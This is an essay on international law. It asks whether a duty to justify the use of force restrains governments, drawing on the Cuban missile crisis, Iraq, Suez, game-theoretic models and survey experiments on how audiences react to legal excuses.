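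Still, two documents suggest that legal advice made some difference. In *Memorandum from McCone to USIB members, October 19*, the head of the CIA, John McCone, described a plan for a blockade without first consulting allies or Latin American governments "unless it proved necessary for legal reasons" to assemble the OAS. Officials rarely write down so plainly what they would do if the law didn't matter. Going to the OAS took an extra day, while the missile sites neared completion and the story was close to leaking. Robert Kennedy also worried that a failed vote would put the president in an impossible position. In the JFK Library's minutes, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said that a sudden air strike had "no support in the law or morality" and must therefore be ruled out. He also feared that it would lead to general war.

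Just Security's *International Law Was Key to Solving the Cold War’s Greatest Crisis* argues that the president's advisers believed they had a legal obligation to seek the OAS's approval. Meeker did, but Acheson and Robert Kennedy did not. Chayes told WGBH that the decision was "over-determined". Many considerations favoured a milder response, and the people who wanted a blockade stressed the legal arguments while those who wanted to bomb played them down. This modest verdict is probably right. The lawyers gave supporters of a blockade a respectable argument in a close debate, and they were a large part of why the United States went to the OAS before stopping any ships, but nobody can show that Kennedy would have bombed Cuba without them.

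The United States did not claim self-defence, so the reporting duty in Article 51 played no part. Chayes recalled that the legal session began with Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, remarking that the Soviets liked legal arguments. The officials expected to have to explain themselves whether or not a treaty required it.

### What the Legal Advisers remember

One crisis can't show how often lawyers change a decision. Michael Scharf (2009), in *International Law in Crisis*, drew on the experience of all ten living former Legal Advisers. Eight met for a day in Washington in 2004, and two who had served under George W. Bush answered questions by email. Eric Posner had argued that states mostly obey international law because it requires what already suits them, so Scharf looked for hard cases by asking each adviser at the meeting about the three most important international crises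 of his time in office.

All ten regarded international law as binding and as a constraint on policy, even where national security was at stake. They had warned their superiors that a breach could strain alliances, and that other states would copy any convenient new reading of a rule. But they said many rules are vague, and most admitted they would naturally favour whichever reasonable interpretation suited the policy. To keep their influence, they felt they had to be seen looking for "a solution for every difficulty".

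Most of the lawyers thought their job changed once the government had decided. Before the decision they gave a candid opinion and argued for lawful options, and afterwards they defended it, even if they personally thought it unlawful. If they are right, a lawyer has the most influence before anyone has drafted a public justification.

Scharf acknowledges that the advisers were recalling events from years earlier, that they picked the crises, and that he picked the quotations. He had also worked in the Legal Adviser's office, and lawyers have an interest in believing that presidents listened to them. Michael Matheson, a former acting Legal Adviser, said that presidents readily accept legal limits in economic and environmental matters but typically decide whether to use force based on what they see as overwhelming security needs. A government that declares an emergency is likely to see its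 own needs as overwhelming too.

### A duty to explain

In *The Legal Adviser's Duty to Explain* (2016), Harold Koh, Legal Adviser under Barack Obama, argued that senior government lawyers who advise in private should also have to explain in public, a duty they owe to their fellow citizens as well as to their ministers. Keitner quotes his name for this duty, a "transparency norm". A lawyer who knows in advance that she will have to defend an operation under her own name has a personal reason to object to an argument she would be embarrassed to repeat.

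Koh's own career shows the limits of this. In 2011 he told a Senate committee that American operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a statute that generally gives a president sixty days to obtain Congress's approval. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed with him. He explained his view at length and in public, and the operations went on. In Britain the duty to explain would fall on ministers, whose job it is to speak publicly for the government, according to Daniel Bethlehem, a former Legal Adviser at the Foreign Office.

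Keitner argues more broadly that governments expect reasons from one another, even when no treaty requires any. She was replying to Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob, who had written that international law lacks a rigorous "culture of justification" (the South African lawyer Etienne Mureinik's phrase) and is mostly concerned with how states behave. She thinks the expectation of reasons encourages officials to reason properly in the first place, because lawyers must usually be able to give a "reasonable" account of an action's legality before the government will consider it. Legislators and campaigners can then press for a stricter standard of what is reasonable.

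How much this restrains a government depends on who decides what is reasonable. In February 2003 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained to the Attorney General that government lawyers gave "dogmatic" advice on international law, even though, in his view, international law almost always allowed a wider range of reasonable interpretations than domestic law.

### Iraq, 2003

British ministers knew well before the invasion of Iraq that they would need a legal justification. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, wrote in 2002 that it would be "inconceivable" for the government to order troops into a conflict without one. If having to give reasons changes decisions, we would expect ministers to have consulted their lawyers early and avoided committing themselves to a war the lawyers couldn't defend.

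They did consult lawyers, and Britain spent months seeking the Security Council's backing, though it had political reasons for that too. But Tony Blair committed himself before he had a favourable opinion. His statement to the House of Commons in January 2003 conflicted with the advice the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, was then giving him. Straw wrote to Goldsmith the next month that express authorization would be safest, but they would probably have to settle for "something less".

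The legal dispute was over whether Resolution 1441, which the Council had adopted in November 2002, already allowed force if Iraq failed to comply. British and American officials who had negotiated the text told Goldsmith that it did, and he accepted their reading between late February and mid-March. His argument depended on Iraq having committed further material breaches of the resolution, and on 14 March he asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair did so the next day, and the invasion began within a week.

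Sir John Chilcot's inquiry called the way the government had arrived at its legal basis for the Iraq war "far from satisfactory", though it declined to say whether the war was legal, which it thought only a court could settle. Goldsmith's legal opinion depended on Blair's finding that Iraq was in further breach. Blair, who wanted the war, had given no clear reasons for that finding, and the inquiry could not establish its basis. It concluded that someone should have asked Goldsmith for written advice on how Blair could decide this without a majority in the Security Council.

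Goldsmith may have changed his mind sincerely, since the negotiators' account was relevant evidence. But by March the army was already in the Gulf, and a lawyer who said no would have had to stop it. In 1962, by contrast, lawyers in three American departments had studied the legal options on Cuba weeks before anyone found the missiles. Kennedy's advisers heard the legal arguments while they were still divided over what to do.

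### When people expect to explain themselves

In an experiment that Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who read the incriminating evidence first were more likely to think him guilty than those who read it last. This bias disappeared among people who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but persisted among those who were told only after reading.

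In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger published a related experiment on political opinions. People who expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know thought about the issues in a more balanced way. Those who knew the listener's opinions shifted their own towards them. Those who learned they would have to explain their views only after stating them put their effort into defending them.

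Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that expecting to explain oneself leads to more self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it. Their audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks. Under other conditions, expecting to explain oneself can have no effect or can make judgement worse. In some experiments, people who had to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant information.

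The Security Council is a poor audience by these standards. A government usually has a good idea of what the United States, Russia and China think of its operation, and all three care a lot about the result. The experiments suggest that the government will tailor its reasons to its friends and become more stubborn towards everyone else. But they tested individuals, many of them students, who had little at stake, and a cabinet that argues for days may behave differently. The finding about timing is more persuasive because it fits what the Legal Advisers said about their own work.

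The experiments varied when people learned that they would have to explain themselves, not when they gave the explanation, so they do not show that treaties should require reasons before a state acts rather than afterwards, as Article 51 does. Members of the UN have known since 1945 that they must report acts of self-defence, so governments always know of this duty before they act. But a minister may never think about a letter that a diplomat will draft next week. The duty can affect her decision only if the treaty brings it to her attention while she is still undecided.

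One way to do this is to require a written legal opinion, dated before the decision, that sets out the facts the government relies on and explains why milder measures would not be enough. The official who will have to defend the decision in public should sign it. The government could keep the opinion secret during the emergency and release it later. Article X.1 of the NPT does much less, because a state gives its reasons only after it has decided to withdraw, and announcing the withdrawal makes the decision harder to reverse.

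In an emergency, a government may have only hours to write its reasons. Meeker could prepare his case overnight partly because the lawyers had done much of the work in August and September. States could also prepare in calmer times by agreeing on which facts would justify an emergency measure, before any of them knew which answer it would want. A government in a crisis would then only have to show that those facts existed.

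Having to write legal reasons doesn't restrain a government if its lawyer writes whatever the minister wants. As he left the meeting on 19 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told Katzenbach, half humorously, "Remember now, you're working for me." An opinion by a lawyer in that position may restrain nobody unless the lawyer also expects someone outside the government to review it.

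## The case that legal reasons are cheap talk, or worse

Even a government whose lawyer writes whatever the minister wants will send the Security Council a letter giving its legal reasons. Sceptics disagree about the effect of such a letter. Some think it has none. Others think it makes force easier to use by reassuring doubtful ministers and allies. Still others worry that another government will later copy a strained argument and loosen the rule. People often combine these complaints, but the first contradicts the other two, because legal reasons that nobody notices can't reassure doubters or loosen a rule.

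### Why selfish states would talk about law

Posner and Goldsmith (2000), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, made the most careful case that legal reasons don't restrain anyone. The paper appeared in a journal in 2002, and they reworked it for their book *The Limits of International Law* (2005). Critics had argued that if governments cared only about power and interest, their leaders wouldn't make legal and moral arguments, because nobody would believe them. Leaders make such arguments all the time, so the critics concluded that governments must care about something else. In response, Posner and Goldsmith set out to show that entirely selfish states would talk the same way.

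Even a selfish state wants partners for trade, loans or alliances. It prefers partners with no hostile plans and with political systems stable enough that they value a long relationship more than a quick gain, but it can't observe either directly. Suppose that states which make good partners usually explain themselves in legal terms. A government that bombs its neighbour and says it wanted an oilfield then reveals that it is a bad partner. If it says it was defending itself, it avoids revealing this, and it loses nothing by saying so. A hostile government will therefore claim self-defence as readily as a peaceful one.

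Game theorists call the result a pooling equilibrium, in which every kind of sender chooses the same message and none would gain by choosing another. Suppose 70 governments out of 100 are peaceful and 30 are hostile. If only the peaceful ones gave legal reasons, anyone who heard a legal reason could be sure the speaker was peaceful. But the hostile governments would notice this and start giving legal reasons too. A listener who heard one would then put the chance that the speaker was peaceful at 70%, the same as before the speaker said anything. All the governments would still keep giving legal reasons, because one that stopped would arouse suspicion.

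Legal talk can achieve more when governments want to coordinate. Suppose two navies share a narrow strait. Both want to avoid collisions, and neither cares much which side it uses. If one announces that its ships will keep to the right, the other can believe it, because a lie would endanger the liar's ships too. The announcement helps prevent collisions even though it is easy to make and binds nobody. Posner and Goldsmith think legal and moral language suits this purpose because individuals already use it to manage cooperation with one another. Governments can use the same language without caring about morality.

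An Article 51 letter could help in the same way. A government that says it is fighting only a militia tells the neighbour's powerful ally that it doesn't want a wider war. The ally has some reason to believe this if a wider war would be ruinous for both sides. So in Posner and Goldsmith's account, legal reasons can help states avoid clashes, but they don't stop a state from doing what it wants.

This is a good answer to the critics. Talking about law doesn't alone show that leaders care about it. But the models prove only that selfish states *could* talk as real ones do. Posner and Goldsmith concluded that legal rhetoric results from strategic incentives and not from a desire to comply, and they would need evidence about actual governments to show that. If half the world's governments cared sincerely about the law and the other half copied them, the speeches would sound much the same.

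The theory has trouble explaining why a government that openly despises international law would still give legal reasons. According to a commentary in Just Security, the Trump administration has been dismissive of international law and of its own lawyers, yet it regularly relies on legal language. The commentary describes the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as an act of aggression under the guise of law enforcement. Other states already know what sort of partner such a government is, so it can hide little from them by talking about law. Perhaps it's addressing people who do care about the law and whose help it needs, such as judges, officers and allied ministers.

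### Whether the talk is really free

Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, agrees with Goldsmith and Posner that scholars should treat states as rational and selfish. But in his review of their book, *The Promise of International Law* (Guzman 2006), he argues that their pessimism doesn't follow from this assumption.

He first complains that they never explain why a state would want to look cooperative. Elsewhere in the book they deny that customary international law (the unwritten rules that states follow as law) independently influences behaviour, and they doubt that treaties can solve problems involving many states. If they are right, a reputation for keeping the law is worth little, and a hostile government has no reason to fake one. They also argue that a state may be reliable about trade but unreliable about the environment, so it is hard to see how its legal talk on one subject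 could convince others that it is reliable in general.

Guzman also points out that nothing in the theory is specific to law. If every state can send a message equally easily, states could just as well judge one another by the colours of their flags or by whether they take part in the Olympics. Goldsmith and Posner simply assume that states treat the absence of legal talk as a bad sign.

He also denies that legal talk takes no money or effort. States spend large sums on litigation and a great deal of their leaders' time on treaties, and in 2003 the United States worked hard but failed to win the Security Council's support over Iraq. But little of this money and effort goes into giving reasons. A diplomat can write an Article 51 letter in an afternoon. Beyond that, the letter hurts the government only if others disbelieve it or catch the government contradicting it.

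Guzman's own explanation relies on that later loss. A state that signals its willingness to follow a rule looks cooperative if it complies and damages its reputation if it doesn't. A government that plans to break the rule expects this damage, so it has more reason to keep quiet. Suppose the risk to their reputations stops 20 of the 30 hostile governments in the earlier example from giving a legal reason. Of the 80 governments that still give one, 70 are peaceful, so hearing a legal reason now raises the chance that the speaker is peaceful from 70% to 87.5%.

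Guzman concedes that the reputational loss from breaking a customary rule may be small. But even a small loss matters to a government that is nearly undecided. Customary law would have no influence at all only if no government were ever in that position, and Guzman is right that this would be surprising. But the claim that customary law has some influence is a weak one. A restraint that works only on the nearly undecided is of little use against a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

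Goldsmith and Posner offered historical cases as well as theory. Guzman quotes the law professor David Golove's complaint that they inferred motives from events and made little effort to look at direct evidence of what decision-makers were thinking. This is a serious objection to any sceptic who says that the lawyers in a crisis had no influence on the decision. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, records of the president's meetings show that some advisers cared about the law and others didn't.

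In 2006, Paul Schiff Berman rejected an assumption that Guzman had been willing to grant, that states come to a decision with fixed interests which the law then either blocks or fails to block. He argued that officials' ideas of what their country needs depend partly on what they regard as proper conduct, and that law helps to form those ideas, often without their noticing. Officials within a state also have different loyalties, and some use international law to win arguments against others. He added that most people who obey domestic law do so without thinking about whether the police might catch them.

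Berman's argument is persuasive about conquest. Most modern foreign ministers probably never consider whether their country would benefit from annexing a neighbour's oilfield, so nobody has to talk them out of it. But the argument is very hard to test, because an official who never considers an act leaves no record of rejecting it. And if law can stop officials from wanting conquest, it might equally lead them to see every distant threat as a matter of self-defence.

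In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), Goldsmith and Posner thought their book had aged well. Its sceptical, social-scientific approach had become normal among scholars, and the hopes many international lawyers held in the 1990s had fared badly. Both observations seem fair, but neither settles much about whether legal reasons restrain states. International law may have restrained some governments even if nationalism and great-power rivalry later weakened it.

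### What a duty changes for a state with weak reasons

A simple hypothetical model illustrates what the two sides disagree about. A government would gain V from an act, such as bombing a militia's depot across the border, but must give reasons for it. There is a probability p that others will discredit those reasons, in which case the government loses L in votes, trade or allied support. It acts if V is greater than p × L. The loss comes from going ahead on bad grounds, rather than from backing down as in Fearon's model.

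Suppose V is 10 and L is 40. A government with strong reasons might put p at 0.1. Its expected loss is then 4, which is less than V, so it bombs the depot. If its reasons are weak and it puts p at 0.5, the expected loss is 20, so it holds back. The government bombs when p is below V/L, which is 0.25 here.

Legal reasons are cheap talk when p × L is close to zero. This can happen because nobody can check the reasons, which makes p small, or because nobody minds if they are false, which makes L small. A treaty can help raise p by requiring specific facts, but it can do much less to raise L. Guzman would say that p × L is often small but V is sometimes only slightly bigger. Berman would say that V itself depends on the law, since officials who have absorbed a rule may see less to gain from breaking it.

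So far the government has had to give reasons, but if no treaty requires them, it can also say nothing. Suppose it would lose 6 by staying silent, because other states would suspect that its reasons were weak but couldn't rule out that it might be protecting a spy. If its reasons are weak, it expects to lose 20 by publishing them and only 6 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet and bombs the depot.

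A duty to justify makes silence a breach of the treaty, which other states can hold against the government, as the International Court did with the United States in *Nicaragua*. If the duty raises the loss from silence from 6 to 15, the government would lose more than the raid is worth whether it published or kept quiet, so it calls off the raid. If the loss rises only to 8, the government goes ahead with the raid and sends no letter. A government with strong reasons acts the same with or without the duty, because it would have published them anyway.

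In this model, the duty restrains only governments that have weak reasons and would otherwise have kept quiet, and only if other states treat a missing letter as far worse than ordinary silence. A treaty does deal with Guzman's point about flags, because once states have promised one another reasons, it isn't arbitrary for them to notice that a government hasn't given any. But if p × L is close to zero, a government that used to say nothing will send a bad letter instead.

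Governments reacted very differently to two Israeli raids on nuclear reactors, one publicly justified and the other unexplained. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and publicly claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria and said nothing, officially acknowledging the raid only in 2018, and few governments protested. Israel had another motive for silence, since boasting might have pushed Syria to retaliate. Still, a government that thought legal claims had no consequences would not have stayed silent to avoid making one, and Israel's silence left its critics no legal claim to reject.

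### Law as permission

The political scientist Ian Hurd thinks the problem with legal reasons is that they matter a great deal. In *The permissive power of the ban on war* (2016), he argued that the UN Charter's ban on war, which most lawyers see as a limit on states, also authorizes wars by supplying an approved reason for them.

Before 1945, Hurd writes, European rulers justified wars by pointing to harms they had suffered, including unpaid debts and dynastic quarrels. The UN Charter ruled out most of these reasons but kept self-defence. A government that can describe its war as defensive now has the backing of a treaty that almost every state has joined, and Hurd thinks this makes it easier to choose force. He measures the success of the Charter's rules by whether states have adopted that justification. By that test the rules have been enormously successful, since nearly every government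 that goes to war now invokes self-defence.

We can represent this by adding one number to the model above, for the trouble that doubters would make for the government. Suppose a raid would gain the government 10, but trouble from doubtful ministers, officers and allies would lose it 12. It does not raid. Then a lawyer finds a respectable argument that reassures half the doubters, and the loss falls to 6. If others are unlikely to discredit the argument, the raid goes ahead. If a duty to justify was the reason the minister consulted the lawyer, the duty would have done harm here.

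Rapp (2022), in *Justifying force*, asked why leaders turn to law, and tested his answer on Britain's intervention at Suez in 1956 and the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. He found that leaders prefer legal reasons to other kinds, and would rather cite a written agreement than unwritten custom, even if the text doesn't fit the case very well. They do this even when it takes time and effort.

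When the United States invaded Grenada, it relied on a treaty that didn't fit the case. A faction of the island's government had killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, and Ronald Reagan's administration cited a request from the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States. The United States didn't belong to that organization, and the defence clause in the organization's treaty covered aggression from outside. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. The treaty persuaded few foreign governments, but it gave Reagan a better justification to cite than his dislike of the island's rulers.

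Rapp's findings fit Hurd's theory, but they don't show that either invasion depended on the legal argument. Posner and Goldsmith would also expect leaders to invoke law. Their theory explains the effort less well, because busy officials don't usually spend days hunting for a treaty article if they think any legal-sounding sentence would do.

### Suez and Iraq

In *The Politics of Justifying Force*, the legal scholar Charlotte Peevers (2013) compares how British governments argued about law, in private and in public, over Suez and the Iraq war. She draws on archives, newspapers, parliamentary debates, polls and evidence to public inquiries. She challenges the belief that justifying force in legal terms necessarily restrains a government. According to the book's description, reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Peevers on Justifying Suez 1956 and Iraq 2003* (2013), public justification may constrain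 a government but may also help it to act, which is a more cautious claim than Hurd's.

During the Suez crisis, the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, warned repeatedly that Britain had no legal case for using force. Anthony Eden didn't want to hear from him. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Kilmuir, supported Eden and told the House of Lords that Britain could use force to protect its nationals and the canal. Eden's government said it was stepping in to separate Egypt and Israel.

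Britain and France could claim to be separating two armies only if the armies were fighting, so they made a secret deal with Israel to bring that about. Their wish for a presentable reason helped to produce the Israeli invasion they then claimed to be stopping, and it didn't make the operation milder. Israel had its own reasons for fighting Egypt, so the pretext wasn't the whole cause of the war. But Suez seems to me the best evidence that a demand for reasons can do harm, because a government that lacks the facts its reason requires may create them. If a treaty listed the facts a state must cite, such a government would know which ones to create.

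Iraq is a more ordinary example of how permission works. *The Chilcot Inquiry* (Peevers 2015), an account of the inquiry's hearings, describes Sir Roderick Lyne questioning Tony Blair about his February 2003 statement to the House of Commons, in which Blair had suggested that an "unreasonable" veto in the Security Council need not stop Britain. This sounded like a legal exception, but the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised that no such exception existed.

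Goldsmith's published opinion was also much simpler than his private advice. On 7 March he gave Blair a long document that set out the arguments on both sides. On 17 March he gave Parliament a written answer of fewer than 400 words, which said that authority to use force existed and mentioned none of his doubts. The Commons voted for war the next day by 412 to 149. Nobody knows how many members the answer swayed, but it reassured those who wanted reassurance. They would have been less reassured if the law had required Goldsmith to publish the longer document.

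The experience of Iraq may have made governments more careful. *International law as shibboleth* (Mitchell, 2023) quotes the lawyer Nigel White's observation that states have since taken "much greater care" to give their actions a legal basis. They may be dropping operations they can't defend, or hiring better lawyers for the same operations.

Hurd accepts that law restrains as well as permits. A government that wants a legal justification will find it harder to do things that have few justifications available, and the Charter makes wars for profit or conquest harder to defend. He also says we can't infer whether there will be more wars or fewer from the fact that decisions about war have become legal questions. This is a large concession, because he thinks the ban makes force easier to choose. If the Charter prevents some wars of conquest and encourages some wars of supposed self-defence,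 then whether it is permissive on balance depends on how many of each there are, and he gives no figures.

Hurd goes too far when he calls the ban "infrangible", meaning that no one can break it. He reasons that lawful self-defence now covers whatever a state's security needs, so a state pursuing its security complies automatically. But other states and courts don't have to accept that state's account of what it needs. Hurd acknowledges that most governments and lawyers thought the invasion of Iraq illegal, and the International Court rejected the American claim of collective self-defence in *Nicaragua*. The word better suits a question that a rule leaves each state to judge for itself. A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty decides whether its own supreme interests are in danger, and it is hard to see how it could break that part of the rule if it is sincere.

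### How strained reasons can loosen a rule

According to the erosion argument, a state that stretches a rule to justify force may get away with it and also give the next government that uses force an example to cite. The example matters because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by looking at how states have applied it, on the theory that the parties know best what they agreed to. Powerful states use force more often and have more lawyers, and Hurd argues that the law therefore tends to move towards what they want.

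His main evidence is the growth of the right of self-defence since 1945. The Charter refers to a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Harold Stassen, a member of the American delegation that helped draft it, said the restriction was intentional because the delegation did not want states to use force in self-defence before an attack. Yet governments and scholars now widely accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They usually cite a formula from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute between Britain and the United States over a raid in 1837, more than a century before the Charter.

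States have also stretched the right of self-defence in other ways. In April 1986, ten days after the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, the United States bombed Libya and called it self-defence. Israel raided Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976 to rescue hostages, and other states have since used self-defence to justify protecting their citizens abroad. American officials later claimed a right to kill members of al-Qaeda and associated forces anywhere in the world if they couldn't capture them. According to *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, the United States propped up the governments of El Salvador and Honduras in the 1980s and undermined Nicaragua's, and justified both policies as self-defence.

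The reasons a government gives at the United Nations can also widen its powers at home. Bradley and Galbraith (2016) found gaps between text and practice in both the UN Charter's rules on force and the American constitutional rules on who may start a war. They argue that the two bodies of law interact, and that this has helped justify a gradual expansion of the president's power to act alone. In 2011, for example, Justice Department lawyers counted the Security Council's credibility among the national interests that allowed Barack Obama to bomb Libya without a vote in Congress.

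In the model, erosion lowers p. Suppose a government in real danger would gain 25 from a strike. Its legal argument is weak, so p is 0.5 and the expected loss is 20. The gain is larger, so it strikes. Other states sympathize and say little. The argument now looks more respectable, and p falls to 0.2 for the next government that uses it. That government would gain only 10 from a strike, so an expected loss of 20 would have deterred it. The expected loss is now 8, so it strikes too. The most desperate governments tend to make the new arguments, and less desperate ones can then use them.

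A duty to justify could speed this up. The United States gave only policy reasons for its action over Kosovo, but a government that must give a *legal* reason will have to stretch an existing rule if none quite covers what it is doing.

But a government doesn't change the law just by making a claim. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts towards the meaning of a treaty if it "establishes the agreement of the parties". If many of them object, there is no agreement. The UN Security Council's condemnation of the Osirak raid made Israel's argument harder for other states to use. Publishing a reason gives other states a chance to reject it, and the law is most likely to erode when they don't make the effort or don't want to offend a friendly government.

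Monica Hakimi advised against stretched legal claims after the American strike on Syria in 2017, but she thinks the erosion of the law has limits. She notes in *Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form* (2018) that the most elastic claims about striking first have not won wide support. Even if they did, they wouldn't permit a state to annex foreign territory. That is some comfort, but a state could still do great damage to its neighbours without annexing them.

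### How far the rules will stretch

The sceptical claims would all be stronger if a competent lawyer could defend any use of force. Other states could then learn nothing about an act from the reasons given for it, a legal justification would be available for every war, and little of the rule would be left to erode. Schachter (1984), in *The Right of States to Use Armed Force*, took this possibility seriously. He observed that every government that uses force invokes the law, and that usually no effective authority can settle whether the law supports it. He could see why people concluded that the rules were a pretext.

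Schachter, an international lawyer at Columbia University, still thought they were wrong about how vague the rules are. The rule against using or threatening force clearly forbids one country from invading another to take its land. The doubts concern borderline cases, such as whether "force" covers arming rebels in another country, or when moving troops amounts to a "threat".

Schachter gave an example of a clever argument that failed. The Charter forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", and some lawyers have read this as allowing force for a harmless purpose, such as securing a legal right. Britain made a version of this argument after its navy swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. The International Court rejected it in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 because it thought only the most powerful states would be able to use such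 a right. Schachter added that hardly any governments or scholars supported the argument, since states very often believe that someone has violated their rights.

Schachter argued that even a hypocritical claim has to be credible, which requires the government's conduct to bear it out. Foreign governments and political parties can also use an official judgment against a state that ignores it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the General Assembly criticized the use of force there, and Islamic countries and some European communist parties that had previously supported Moscow took notice. Schachter didn't think the vote alone had changed their minds, but he counted it as a political setback for the Soviet Union.

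He acknowledged that several governments had continued to use force after others judged it illegal, and that he could not say with confidence that any had refrained because it expected such a judgment. In the model's terms, he had a good argument that p is often well above zero, because people can tell many bad legal reasons from good ones. He had much less evidence about L, the loss a government suffers when people recognize its reasons as bad.

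## Whether audiences punish weak reasons

Schachter had little evidence that giving a bad legal reason does a government much harm. Political scientists have since tried to measure the harm with survey experiments. They describe a crisis to several hundred or several thousand people, changing one detail, such as how the accused government explains itself, and compare the answers. Because people are assigned to versions at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from that detail.

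The experiments are relevant to both parts of the previous section's model, the probability p that others discredit a government's reasons and the loss L that the government suffers if they do.

### When nobody disputes the facts

In 2019 two political scientists asked 2,009 Americans, 2,198 Britons and 2,051 French people about a civil war in an unnamed country. Each person read that, according to recent reports, the government's forces were either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans' average approval of how the government was fighting was 0.57 among those told it was following the law and 0.42 among those told it was violating the law. The gap was wider in Britain (0.56 against 0.38) and narrower in France (0.52 against 0.43).

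People were less ready to act on their disapproval. On a seven-point scale running from sanctions to aid, the American average was 5.0 for a government that followed the law and 4.5 for one that didn't. In Britain, 16% would have sent troops to help a government that followed the law, and 12% to help one that didn't. Still, the law mattered more to Americans when they had more at stake, the reverse of what a sceptic would have expected. In a follow-up with 549 Americans in 2024, breaking the law lowered approval from 0.55 to 0.35 if the war affected important American interests, but only from 0.53 to 0.43 if it didn't.

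The survey had told these people who was breaking the law, so they didn't have to judge for themselves. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger (2021) didn't mention the law to their respondents. They told 3,000 Americans that the United States had invaded a fictional country, Esor, whose government sheltered terrorists. One group read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, another read that they posed no known threat, and a third wasn't told whether they posed a threat. Compared with the third group, support for the invasion on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.15 higher in the first group and 0.10 lower in the second.

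That is roughly the difference between a strong claim of self-defence and a hopeless one, and people noticed it without legal training. Of those surveyed, 22% had never heard of the laws of war, and another 45% knew the laws existed but not what they required.

The same people then chose between pairs of air attacks on Esor. They were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an attack if its target was a military commander or a military power plant rather than a civilian official. They were 20 points more likely to choose it if it would contribute crucially to victory rather than insignificantly, and 31 points less likely if it would kill about 2,000 civilians rather than hardly any. Whether those civilians worked in munitions factories made almost no difference. Some moral philosophers think it should, but the law protects civilians either way, so people's choices were closer to the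 law than to those philosophers' view.

American lives mattered far more than any of this. When people chose between strategies for the whole war, an increase in American soldiers killed from 200 to 20,000 put them off about as much as an increase in foreign civilians killed from 3,000 to three million. A government that says its own soldiers will die unless it breaks a rule can probably expect sympathy at home.

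So L isn't zero, at least in people's opinions. But Dill and Schubiger told their respondents what the intelligence said, and nobody in the survey's scenario disputed it. In 2003 the British public had no such undisputed account of the intelligence when judging Tony Blair's finding that Iraq was in further breach of its obligations.

### What an excuse is worth

Accused governments usually respond, and Morse and Pratt (*Smoke and Mirrors*, 2025) tested how much this helps them. In September 2024, about 2,800 Americans read two stories set five years in the future. In one, news outlets reported that a foreign country's troops might have invaded its neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government had reportedly jailed members of opposition groups without charge, and dozens had died.

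The accused government declined to comment, denied the facts, rejected the rule, or claimed an exception, which Morse and Pratt call an applicability challenge. In the invasion story, the government denied the facts by blaming separatists in the neighbouring country. When it rejected the rule, it admitted the attack but called the traditional limits on force obsolete. When it claimed an exception, it also admitted the attack but said it was an emergency defence measure against countries that harbour terrorists.

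People then said how strongly they would support condemning the government, imposing economic penalties on it, trying to expel it from the UN Human Rights Council, and helping its victims. Morse and Pratt combined the answers into one score for willingness to punish. Compared with declining to comment, a denial lowered the score by 0.16 and claiming an exception lowered it by 0.28, or about a fifth and a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Rejecting the rule had no statistically significant effect.

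Denials made people less certain that the government had committed the act. Exception claims didn't change how certain people were, but made them think the act was less bad. Rejecting the rule was a poor choice because it made people more certain of the government's guilt without reducing their outrage.

The excuse made more than three times as much difference as knowing whether the country was a democracy, and about one and a half times as much as knowing whether it had a history of obeying international law. Governments evidently have something to gain by looking for a legal reason, and anyone who thinks the words have no effect at all has to explain this result.

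But the result is uncomfortable for the restraint view too. The invasion had already happened, and the exception claim helped the accused government by making people less willing to do anything about it. Ian Hurd would predict something close to this. The result also fits Posner and Goldsmith's view better than it first appears, since they expect governments to give legal reasons to avoid the suspicion that silence arouses.

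In the previous section's example, a government with weak reasons kept quiet because publishing them would have hurt it more, but here silence did more damage. If real audiences behave this way, a duty to justify only requires such a government to publish an excuse it would have published anyway. Israel's two reactor raids point the other way, since the unexplained one drew far less protest. The most likely explanation is that silence helps a government while few others are accusing it and hurts it once the accusation is in the news, as it already was at the start of Morse and Pratt's stories.

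The study didn't compare a good exception claim with a bad one, so it can't show directly whether people can tell them apart. But the claim it used was weak. The government said only that it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists, and didn't mention any attack on it, which is the first thing a lawyer would have asked about. The claim still worked better than anything else the government could say.

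### Facts are easier to rebut than excuses

Some respondents also read a reply from a UN expert body. When the government had denied the invasion, the UN body said physical evidence and witnesses confirmed that it had happened, and this reply cancelled all the benefit of the denial. When the government had claimed an exception, the UN body said the invasion was a flagrant violation and worries about terrorism didn't justify it. This reply raised willingness to punish by only 0.1, so the government was still about 0.18 better off than if it had said nothing. A reminder that critics have accused the UN of bias made no significant difference to either result.

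Morse and Pratt offer two guesses about why the UN did worse against the excuse. Americans may trust the UN to establish facts but not to tell them what is right, or people may change their minds more readily about facts than about values, whoever is speaking.

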